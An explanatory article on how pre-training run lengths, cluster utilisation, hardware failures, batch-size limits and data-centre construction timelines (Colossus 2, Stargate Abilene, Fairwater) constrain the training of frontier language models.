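# How data-centre construction and architecture changes constrain frontier pre-training

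## The stages of training a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Almost all of them are large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on a huge collection of it, and that developers then train further to answer questions, write code and work through problems. The first and usually longest stage, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and a data centre able to hold the chips for a much larger model can take a year or more to build. Pre-training also produces a set of numbers that fits one particular model design. Forecasters of AI progress therefore often treat data-centre construction and design changes as limits on its speed. How much these slow progress depends on the steps a developer takes to make a new model, and their order.

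### Parameters, tokens and clusters

A language model consists of a fixed pattern of arithmetic and a set of numbers that the arithmetic uses, called parameters or weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and training adjusts them.

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Developers can use different lists, so their token counts are only roughly comparable. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose list also includes sequences of several words. Its training text is 12.5 trillion tokens, but would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other lists compared.

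Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the computation used to train xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 at around 500 trillion trillion operations, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to perform that many. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year.

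Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processors (GPUs). A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 of them in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one training run, which requires them to keep exchanging results. In a 2026 lecture, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Sam Foreman of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, described such a run as a single job running in lockstep across thousands of servers, where the failure of any one server stops them all.

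### From small experiments to release

The largest training run comes late in the process, after developers have trained many small models to settle choices that would be too expensive to get wrong at full size. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the whole sequence for six open models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team used such tests to choose the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between updates to its weights. For each setting, the team tried nine learning rates (how far each update moves the weights). Halving the batch lowered the loss, the measure of prediction error, by roughly 3 to 5 per cent on training text. On held-out text it helped much less, and in one case not at all. Based on these results, the team halved the planned batch for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. Developers keep the settings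 they choose through such experiments but discard the small models' weights.

Pre-training then starts from random weights. At each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every token on its list, and training nudges the weights so that the token which really comes next gets a higher one. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, the aim is to maximise, averaged over the training texts,

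Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 15.1 trillion tokens this way. The result is the base model, which has broad knowledge and fluent language but no particular disposition to follow instructions. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the run from which it can resume after a crash. A full checkpoint holds more than the weights: Foreman lists the optimiser's running statistics, which take about twice the space of the weights, and the run's position in the data. For a model of 20 billion parameters that came to 232 gigabytes.

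Mid-training continues with the same objective on a smaller, selected body of text. The text is usually weighted towards mathematics, code and long documents, and developers often use this stage to extend the context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once. In *K2-Horizon*, mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens and extended the window from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term's reported first use to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition. Some developers count mid-training as the end of pre-training and others as a separate stage, which affects comparisons of their timetables.

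Everything after that and before release is post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the words of good example answers. Reasoning training instead uses reinforcement learning, where the model has no example answer to copy. The model writes out long solutions, or acts in a test environment such as a search engine or a simulated computer. A grader, usually a program that checks the outcome, scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever succeeded. The K2 Team trained five specialist models this way, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes and finished with another round of fine-tuning. Other developers put the fine-tuning first, so the order is partly a matter of preference.

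Each stage generally starts from the weights produced by the previous one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that reran the later training of the small open model OLMo 2 1B, describes this sequence. Mid-training started from the final pre-trained model, and fine-tuning started from the mid-trained model. The fine-tuned model was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, each starting from the model before it.

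Safety training takes place partly within other training stages. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model from the Korean company SK Telecom. Safety examples make up just under 1 per cent of the model's nine million fine-tuning examples, and safety is one of several goals in the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers test models throughout the process, with a last round of safety checks near the end. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training with safeguards at deployment and monitoring afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the steps often overlap in practice.

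*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full timetable for training an open model with 32 billion parameters. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the reasoning model. Pre-training on the main body of text took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024. Mid-training took about a day and a half, and extending the context window took another day. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the team ran its steps several times to find settings that worked. The 56 days exclude the team's earlier work developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. They also exclude a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, which produced an improved version after the first release.

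Leading companies seldom publish anything comparable, and there is no good reason to think their proportions match those of a model this small. But the later stages use the same kind of hardware as pre-training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model whose developer ran post-training on the same cluster of 2,048 GPUs it had used for pre-training. With a shared cluster, a long run of either stage delays the next run of the other.

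### The parts of a transformer

A model's architecture is the fixed pattern of arithmetic in which its weights are used. Nearly all frontier models use some variant of the transformer, whose parts are easiest to see in a small, plain example. *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026) gives the dimensions of a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The parameter counts below follow from those dimensions, assuming the standard layout.

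First, the tokeniser, a separate piece of software, cuts text into tokens and gives each its number on a list of 50,304 entries. An embedding table then supplies a vector of 2,048 numbers for each entry. The table has about 103 million parameters. The model adds a second vector to mark the token's position in the text.

From here on, each token has its own running vector of 2,048 numbers, which passes through 22 layers in turn. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Each layer takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream rather than replacing it, so later layers work with the sum of everything earlier layers contributed.

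Attention, the first half of each layer, moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. It does this 32 times in parallel, on slices of 64 numbers, and a fourth matrix prepares the result for the residual stream. The four matrices hold about 17 million parameters per layer. The other half, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 8,192 numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 2,048. This uses about 34 million parameters, twice as many as attention. After the last layer, the model compares each final vector with the rows of the embedding table to get a probability for every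 possible next token. The 22 layers, at roughly 50 million parameters each, and the embedding table make up the model's 1.2 billion parameters.

The most common architecture change in large models is the mixture of experts, which replaces a layer's single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Most layers of the largest *K2-Horizon* model have 192 experts and use eight for each token, plus one that all tokens share, so only about 23 billion of the model's 375 billion parameters are used for each token. A smaller model in the same family also applies the idea to attention, replacing the single matrix that produces values with 64 alternatives. Other changes alter the width of the residual stream, the number of layers, or how far back attention reaches.

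### Weights and reusable assets

When a developer finishes a model, it has the weights and a stock of data, software and know-how. The weights work only in the architecture they were trained in, but much of the rest could be reused for a different model.

| Stage | Takes in | Weights it hands on | Reusable assets it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Candidate designs and data mixes | None | Training settings, choice of data |
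| Pre-training | Random weights, trillions of tokens | The base model | Tokeniser, cleaned text, training code |
| Mid-training | The base model, selected text | A model with a longer context window and stronger technical skills | Long documents, worked solutions |
| Reasoning training and other post-training | The mid-trained model, example answers, tasks | A model that follows instructions and reasons at length | Example answers, tasks, test environments, graders |
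| Safety training and testing | The model during and after post-training | The released model | Safety examples, tests |

SK Telecom's move from A.X K1 to A.X K2 shows what a developer can and can't reuse when it changes a model's architecture. The company raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256, changed how the layers normalise their inputs, and trained the new model from scratch, without the old weights. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, it kept the same tokeniser and left most of the data pipeline unchanged. It also used the old safety examples as a starting point for a larger set.

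Reusability has limits. A new tokeniser makes all previously tokenised text useless, though the raw text survives, and Foreman warns against having to process trillions of tokens a second time. Training settings are even less reusable, since a learning rate that suits one model can ruin another of a different size. Reasoning problems that challenged the last model may be too easy for the next. But a grader that checks whether a program passes its tests works equally well on code from any model.

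### The two claims

The first claim is that the computing power of the largest available cluster, multiplied by the months a developer will wait, caps the size of a training run in FLOP. We can't infer from this cap alone how good the resulting model will be.

SK Telecom planned its training this way on a smaller scale. It had 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs for about 70 days, so it calculated the FLOP they could provide, treated that total as fixed, and chose the number of parameters to fit. It pre-trained on about 8.2 trillion of some 16.2 trillion candidate tokens because the schedule and budget allowed no more. For frontier models, Epoch AI starts from the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalent GPUs used to train Grok 4 and extends the fivefold yearly growth. After two years, the largest run would need about 2.5 million, or fewer if developers train for longer. If the claim holds, and developers already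 use their biggest cluster for as long as they are willing to, they cannot scale up further until the next cluster is ready.

The second claim is that a developer who changes a model's architecture must discard the old weights, pre-train a new base model, and then repeat mid-training, reasoning training, safety training and testing, even if all the data and graders are ready. This claim could be wrong in two separate ways. The old weights might be of some use in the new architecture, through a process called conversion, and the later stages might go faster the second time.

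The second claim matters a good deal to people who think that AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves. In a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought (2025) examines the objection that such systems could not improve at an accelerating pace if each new generation needed a long training run from scratch. Both claims can be tested, and the evidence on each follows, starting with the length of a pre-training run.

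## How long a pre-training run takes

The length of a run depends on how much arithmetic the model needs and how fast the cluster can do it. For every token, training performs about six operations per parameter. Two of them carry the token forward through the model, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four go on working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. In a mixture of experts only the active parameters count, which are the ones a given token passes through. For N active parameters and D tokens, the training compute in FLOP is therefore about

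C = 6 × N × D.

This leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with each other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts that at about 2 per cent of the total pre-training computation for Beam, an open model from Reflection with 23.4 billion active parameters.

Dividing compute by the speed of the cluster gives the time:

time = C / (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation).

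Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both pre-trained in 2024, each used about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and possibly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures did not come from the developers. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, the run would take 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

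A cluster of 400,000 newer Blackwell chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, is ten times as fast and could finish the same job in about nine days. If the developer trains for 100 days instead, it can use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than eleven times as much as before. According to the essay, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, should have at least 400,000 of these chips in 2026.

Developers can thus use a new cluster for a shorter run, a larger run, or many runs at once. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated for Epoch AI that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI took to train GPT-4. Lee expected another Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

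### What measured runs look like

The 40 per cent in the example looks high compared with recent reports. Beam's pre-training is a good test of the formula because Reflection published nearly every number in it. The model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips and put their peak speed at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. At peak speed the run would have taken 2.8 days, but it took 21.9, so the chips averaged about 13 per cent of their peak.

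Low utilisation accounts for most of the gap. When the run was going smoothly, the chips achieved 21 per cent of their peak, but slow periods after restarts brought the average down to 18 per cent. With that average, the formula gives 15.5 days. The run also spent only 77 per cent of its calendar time on work that ended up in the final model, a share called goodput. Dividing 15.5 days by 0.77 gives about 20 days, reasonably close to the real figure. So the formula works, but only if we know both percentages, and developers of closed models publish neither. If the 100,000-chip run in the example ran at Beam's 21 per cent utilisation instead of 40, it would take five and a half months rather than three.

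| Model | Chips | Length of pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 24,000 A100s | 90–100 days | Outside estimates |
| BLOOM-176B | 384 A100s | 3.5 months | Foreman |
| OPT-175B | About 1,000 A100s | 2 months | Foreman |
| Olmo 3 32B | 512 GPUs, then 1,024 | 44.5 days | Developer's report |
| A.X K2 | 512 B200s | About 70 days | Developer's report |
| EngGPT2 | Up to 512 A100s | 23 days | Developer's report |
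| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 days | Developer's report |

The figures for GPT-4 are fairly consistent. *Slowdown After 2028* puts its compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 90 to 100 days on 24,000 A100s would need a utilisation of about a third. For Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, Foreman lists 54 days on 16,000 H100s. That can hardly be the whole run, because the same essay gives the model's compute as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 72 days even at 40 per cent utilisation.

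Some developers report chip-hours. DeepSeek's V3 paper, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model's full training, equivalent to 58 days on 2,000 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports both chip-hours and duration for its pre-training, which used about 235,000 GPU-hours over 23 days, again at 21 per cent of peak speed. At that rate, the total is about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixtieth of Beam's, though the two runs took almost the same time.

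Cluster size is therefore a poor guide to how long a run takes. Developers seem to choose a model they can train on their cluster in the time available, as SK Telecom did when it fixed A.X K2's compute in advance. All the runs in the table lasted between three weeks and about three and a half months, even though the largest cluster was more than 60 times the size of the smallest. None of the recent runs in the table was at the frontier, and developers have not published the chip counts, token counts or durations of the largest runs of 2025 and 2026. About a hundred days is a reasonable guess for those runs, based mainly on GPT-4 and Llama 3.

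### Failures, restarts and loss spikes

Since one failed server stops the whole run, a run's failure rate is the sum of its servers' failure rates. Foreman's rule of thumb is that a server fails about once a year, so a job on 16,000 servers would stop about 44 times a day. For Llama 3, Foreman counts 419 failures in 54 days, or one every three hours. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 1.4 failures per server per year, in line with the rule of thumb. Software handled 99 per cent of these failures without human help.

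Newer chips may fail more often. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of one production cluster in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. But a job can often resume on the same machines after a failure. Restarting this way resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a separate study that used 256 GPUs.

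A failure costs the run everything since its latest checkpoint, so engineers have to choose how often to save. Suppose a save stops training for w seconds, failures come every M seconds on average, and the run saves every τ seconds. Saving then takes up a share w/τ of the time. Each failure wastes half an interval on average, which adds a share τ/2M. The total is lowest when

τ = √(2wM).

Foreman measured a 23.6-second pause in training each time a 20-billion-parameter model was saved. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 12 minutes, and saving and redoing lost work take up nearly 7 per cent of the time. With a failure every half hour, the best interval is 5 minutes and the loss is about 16 per cent. Copying the checkpoint into ordinary memory first and writing it to disk in the background cuts the pause to 5.4 seconds and the loss at this higher failure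 rate to about 8 per cent. The first version of this method that Foreman describes crashed the job because the background writes competed with training traffic on the same network.

Restarting takes time too. Beam's pre-training run recovered from failures 103 times. The median time from a failure to the next training step was 9.7 minutes, slightly more than half of it spent detecting the fault, shutting down the job and rescheduling it. The run then took about another 50 minutes to return to 95 per cent of its usual speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before reaching that speed. For the last fifth of the run, the team changed its alert thresholds, how often it saved checkpoints and how it detected bad hardware. Goodput rose from 73 to 92 per cent, which means much of the lost time was avoidable.

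If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour at Llama 3's failure rate and every 20 minutes at Beam's. A developer who needed an hour to recover from each failure would never get back to full speed. Developers evidently do train on clusters of about this size, so they must have faster ways to recover, or ways to keep the rest of the run going while they replace a failed part. Goodput on such a run could therefore be higher or lower than Beam's.

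Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error, can interrupt a run even when the hardware is working. Many pass within a few steps, but others ruin the weights, and the team has to return to an earlier checkpoint. The training run for the largest *K2-Horizon* model saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. It went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike.

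Near step 200,520 of that run, the loss kept spiking, and training resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times. It got past the spikes only after going back another 500 steps. The K2 Team checked whether the size of the proposed weight updates could predict a spike, and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before one. Still, the deepest rollback lost 4,217 of 450,000 steps, or just under 1 per cent of the run. For Beam, low utilisation and slow recovery from crashes mattered far more.

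### Why adding chips stops helping

A site that can do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month almost certainly couldn't do a single one in 1.3 days (a month divided by 23). Each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the steps have to happen one after another. More chips can only make each step faster or allow each step to cover more text.

Most of the extra chips are used to process more text in each step. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, and the groups then average their results before changing the weights. Doubling a small batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change, so the model needs about half as many steps. Once the batch is large, the estimate is already good enough that adding more text hardly improves it. The critical batch size marks the transition between these two cases.

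Researchers at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2018. In its usual form, a model that trains with batch size B to a given level of loss needs

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B) steps and D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit) tokens.

*Power Lines* (2025) defines the critical batch size, B_crit, as D_min divided by S_min, where D_min is the smallest number of tokens that could be enough for training and S_min is the smallest number of steps. At this batch size, training takes twice D_min tokens and twice S_min steps. If a developer then doubles the batch size and the number of chips, the number of steps falls by only a quarter, while the number of tokens, and so the compute, rises by half. Adding more chips cannot reduce the number of steps below S_min.

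The critical batch size grows with the amount of training text, and fairly slowly. *Power Lines* quotes a fit from earlier work on a model with 302 million parameters:

B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47,

with both quantities in tokens. Applied to a run of 15 trillion tokens, it gives about 36 million. That is a long way to stretch a fit from a small model, but the largest K2-Horizon model did use a batch of 34 million tokens for 15.1 trillion tokens of text. The K2 Team had first planned on 67 million, close to the 63 million of DeepSeek-V3, and halved it after the small experiments described earlier. For 33 trillion tokens the fit gives about 52 million. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batches of up to 94.4 million tokens on that much text, so either the fit is too low for large models or DeepSeek accepted some waste in exchange for speed.

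*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports the main pattern, in which the number of steps falls much more slowly beyond a critical batch size that depends mostly on the token count. But *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the original formula no longer fits the way developers vary the learning rate during a run, and proposes another relation between tokens and steps. The exact point at which extra chips stop being worthwhile is therefore uncertain, but its existence isn't seriously disputed.

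Splitting the model itself across chips can also make each step faster. Different chips then handle different layers, experts or parts of a matrix, which requires constant communication. Foreman recommends this for supercomputer jobs so large that spreading the batch over all the machines would exceed the critical size. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 220 billion parameters on Aurora, a US government supercomputer. They kept about 90 per cent of the ideal speed-up when they went from 384 to 12,288 processors. That result measures how fast the machine processes text, not how much the model learns from each token.

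Beam's batch was about 50 million tokens, so its pre-training took roughly 470,000 steps, at about three seconds of productive time each. With the same number of steps, the nine-day run in the first example would have to finish one every 1.6 seconds, for a model that needs about 90 times as much compute in total. A larger batch would reduce the number of steps but could waste compute. A new cluster's extra speed is easier to use on a larger model than on a very short run, because a larger model gives every chip more to do in each step. Larger models also tend to be trained on more text, which raises the critical batch size.

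### The best length for a run

If a cluster is too small for the run a developer wants, the developer can train for longer. But a long run commits the developer to the chips and methods available when it starts, and a rival who starts later can use better ones. If the run is long enough, the rival will get a better result despite starting later.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on date R and has a fixed budget. Chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and the developer can't change either once the run has started. A run of length T starts at R − T, so its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute, is proportional to

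T × exp(g(R − T)).

The first factor rewards a longer run and the second a later start. The derivative with respect to T is exp(g(R − T)) × (1 − gT), which is zero when

T = 1/g.

At this length, starting a week later gains as much from better chips and methods as it loses in training time, so the optimal run is shorter when chips and methods improve faster.

The answer depends heavily on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues worked through several cases, using the growth rates they had in 2022:

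| What improves while the developer waits | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same three, with new chips joining during the run | 10.2 months |

A growing budget is a reason to wait only if the developer can't spend the later money on the same run. Once the developer can add new chips partway through, budget growth no longer affects the calculation for chips alone, and the best length returns to 3.6 years. New algorithms are harder to add partway through, because a developer largely settles the design and training method at the start. The last case in the table, which Epoch added in May 2026, therefore comes to less than a year.

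Epoch AI has since updated the case in which both chips and algorithms improve. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Adding the natural logarithms of these yearly factors gives the continuous rate, g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so 1/g is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in these rates, Epoch puts the best run length between 6.1 and 14.2 months, with 90 per cent confidence.

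Nearly all of that uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. The best run lasts about 14 months if they improve 1.7-fold a year, but less than 6 months if they improve sixfold. Estimates of this rate differ widely, as the later section on algorithmic progress explains.

Epoch also estimates, based on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the best length in May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, longer runs could no longer add to the growth in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers made up the difference with more chips. They could build clusters faster or spread a run over several clusters, the subjects of the next two sections.

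### Do developers actually choose this way?

The model describes a developer who wants the most effective compute per dollar by a fixed date. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post that students wrote in a mentoring programme with Epoch's own researchers, argues that real developers don't behave like this. It objects in particular to the assumption that chips improve smoothly. New chips appear every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets no better hardware. It also objects to the assumption that chips are worth nothing when the run ends. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any length of time, its best strategy under the model would be to wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous cluster, which is impossible. Sevilla and colleagues had mentioned renting but set it aside, reasoning that the companies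 with the largest runs usually own their chips.

The students then looked at data from 95 training runs. The average run used a type of GPU that had been on the market for 2.54 years, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. The model predicts that within any one year, longer runs should use less cost-effective chips, since they had to start earlier. The data showed this pattern only in 2016, for which there were just four runs. People from the open research group EleutherAI told the students that hardware and software progress is too unpredictable to plan around in this way.

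This is good evidence about how developers make decisions, but weaker evidence about the upper limit. Most of the 95 runs were far from the frontier, and a university group with old GPUs has no reason to choose the run length that would be best for a company in a race. The longest run lasted six months, which rules out only the strictest version of the limit. The students put that version at 5.4 months after updating one of the growth rates. They concluded with more than 95 per cent confidence that the model doesn't describe how researchers chose their run lengths, but they still found its limits plausible.

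Epoch accepted part of the criticism. It replied that developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. But it expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. Epoch wrote in its update that allowing for hardware arriving in jumps would probably not change the conclusion much. Sevilla and colleagues had also argued that the limit applies even if no developer plans this way. Many developers start runs at different times, so the largest new model at any time will come from the developer whose start date happened to give a run closest to the best length.

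Runs can also be much shorter than the formula's optimum because the gain from reaching it is small. With Epoch's rates, a three-month run that ends on the same day as an 8.6-month run still has about two thirds of its effective compute, because it started later with better chips and methods. A 4.3-month run has more than 80 per cent. A crash, a bad design choice or a rival's release can easily cancel the gain from a longer run. The argument is better for setting an upper limit on run length than for predicting it, so the 2027 crossing date is uncertain. Someone who expects competition to keep runs near three months has no reason to expect nine-month runs by then.

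The ceiling also limits how much a developer waiting for a new cluster can gain by training longer on the old one. Extending a run from three months to 8.6 months multiplies its compute by about 2.9. At its recent rate of fivefold a year, frontier training compute grows by the same factor in about eight months. A longer run can therefore make up for a new cluster that is a few months late, but not for one that is years away.

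## How long a new training cluster takes to build

A new cluster can take from several months to several years to build. xAI, now SpaceXAI, had the first part of its Colossus 2 site in Memphis running less than eight months after crews began clearing the ground. Microsoft needed 33 months for the first building of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. A site of one gigawatt, about the size of the largest in 2026, takes between 1 and 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

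A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), enough to power around a million US homes. IT power is the electricity that a site's computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and is typically 20 to 40 per cent higher. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per GW of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works.

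### The steps of the build

Developers choose sites mainly for power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says a site is valuable if it has a large power connection, completed work on joining the grid, permits, equipment and an established builder. An empty field has none of these, but the three best-documented sites all had a head start. Colossus 2 began beside an existing building, Microsoft took over land once meant for a Foxconn factory, and the site of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, already had a 200 MW substation dating from 2022. Counting from groundbreaking therefore understates how long it takes to build a cluster from scratch.

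A new data centre needs permits for construction, water, and air pollution from any backup diesel generators or gas turbines. Developers can apply before they have funding. Some projects also need a federal environmental review, which took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI's September 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

A developer can get electricity from the grid by signing a contract with a utility and building a substation, whose transformers lower the voltage to a usable level, or it can generate power on site. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI expects those that serve AI to take two to three. Smaller gas turbines can be much quicker to install. Colossus 2 had several in place about six months after ground clearing, though they were not yet fully connected.

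Builders install the cooling equipment while they put up the building's shell. Abilene's first building looked nearly finished, with its chillers in place, after 13 months. Chips take tens of weeks from order to delivery. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering racks there in June 2025, about three months before the interior work was due to finish.

Technicians then connect the racks to power, cooling and the network. They run test loads, a step called burn-in, to find faulty parts before a long training run starts. Companies rarely publish separate times for these steps. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which has to cover the interior, the racks and the network.

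| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review, if needed | 4.5 years | US average, 2010–2018 |
| Large power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch's estimate |
| On-site gas turbines | Under 8 months | Colossus 2, from clearing to connection |
| 1 GW substation | About 20 months or more | Abilene, from clearing to near completion |
| Shell and cooling | 13 months | Abilene's first building |
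| Buying chips | About 6 months | Epoch's estimate |
| Interior, racks and network | About 5 months | Epoch's default, counted from a finished roof |

A developer who built a power plant, then the shell, then ordered chips and then fitted out the building would need four to five years. Abilene's first building took 16 months because most of this work overlapped. But racks can't be installed until the building has a roof, and chips can't run without power and cooling, so the opening date depends on whichever of the building, chips, power and cooling is ready last.

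Judging by the table, that will usually be power if the site starts with none. Colossus 2, for example, had enough chillers for about 200 MW by 8 September 2025, but its turbines in nearby Mississippi still lacked full connections. They looked connected on 19 October, around the time the first cluster came online. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have put them across the state border to get faster approval.

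Once a campus has power, work inside the buildings can become the slower part. At Fairwater, the first building's cooling and generators looked complete nearly seven months before the building started running. At Abilene, the big substation looked finished in July 2026, when four roofed buildings still needed their interiors fitted out. But satellite images can't show whether chips have arrived, so late deliveries could explain some of these delays.

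### Planned and actual dates at three sites

Epoch tracks three milestones using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch counts construction as started at the first visible clearing or building work. It counts a site as operational at the first sign of a live electrical load, or when a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. The last milestone is 1 GW of facility power, which a campus can reach before it is complete. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the range of up to 3.6 years as the time from construction to operation, but Epoch measured it to the 1 GW milestone, which can come much later than first operation.

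| Site | Ground clearing | First operation | 1 GW, as forecast in November 2025 | 1 GW, latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | February 2026 | By June 2026 (15 months) |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | July 2026 | November 2026 (29 months) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 (33 months) | None given | About February 2027 (43 months) |

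The latest dates for reaching a gigawatt come from Epoch's estimates for each building and its usual allowance for cooling and other overheads. With that allowance, Fairwater's first two buildings total between 0.9 and 1.0 GW, so its date is approximate.

Colossus 2 missed its twelve-month target by up to four months but was still by far the fastest of the three. Its first cluster had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. A second cluster of similar size had followed by April 2026. By mid-June, Epoch AI estimated the site at 946 MW of IT power, with as much computing power as 1.1 million H100 chips. A third building should bring the site to about 1.5 GW in early 2027.

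Abilene has eight buildings of about 103 MW each. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, two were running by the end of 2025 and four by May 2026. On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six, or 75 per cent of the campus, to its customer, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch estimates 1 November for both, because the eighth building was about seven months behind the third.

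Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) is gloomier, saying that a site planned for March 2026 might not have full power until mid-2027. Oracle's later statement makes that look too pessimistic for most of the campus, but it doesn't establish when the last quarter of it opened. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operating. Days later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, which is only two buildings' worth, and Epoch moved its date for the other two to May.

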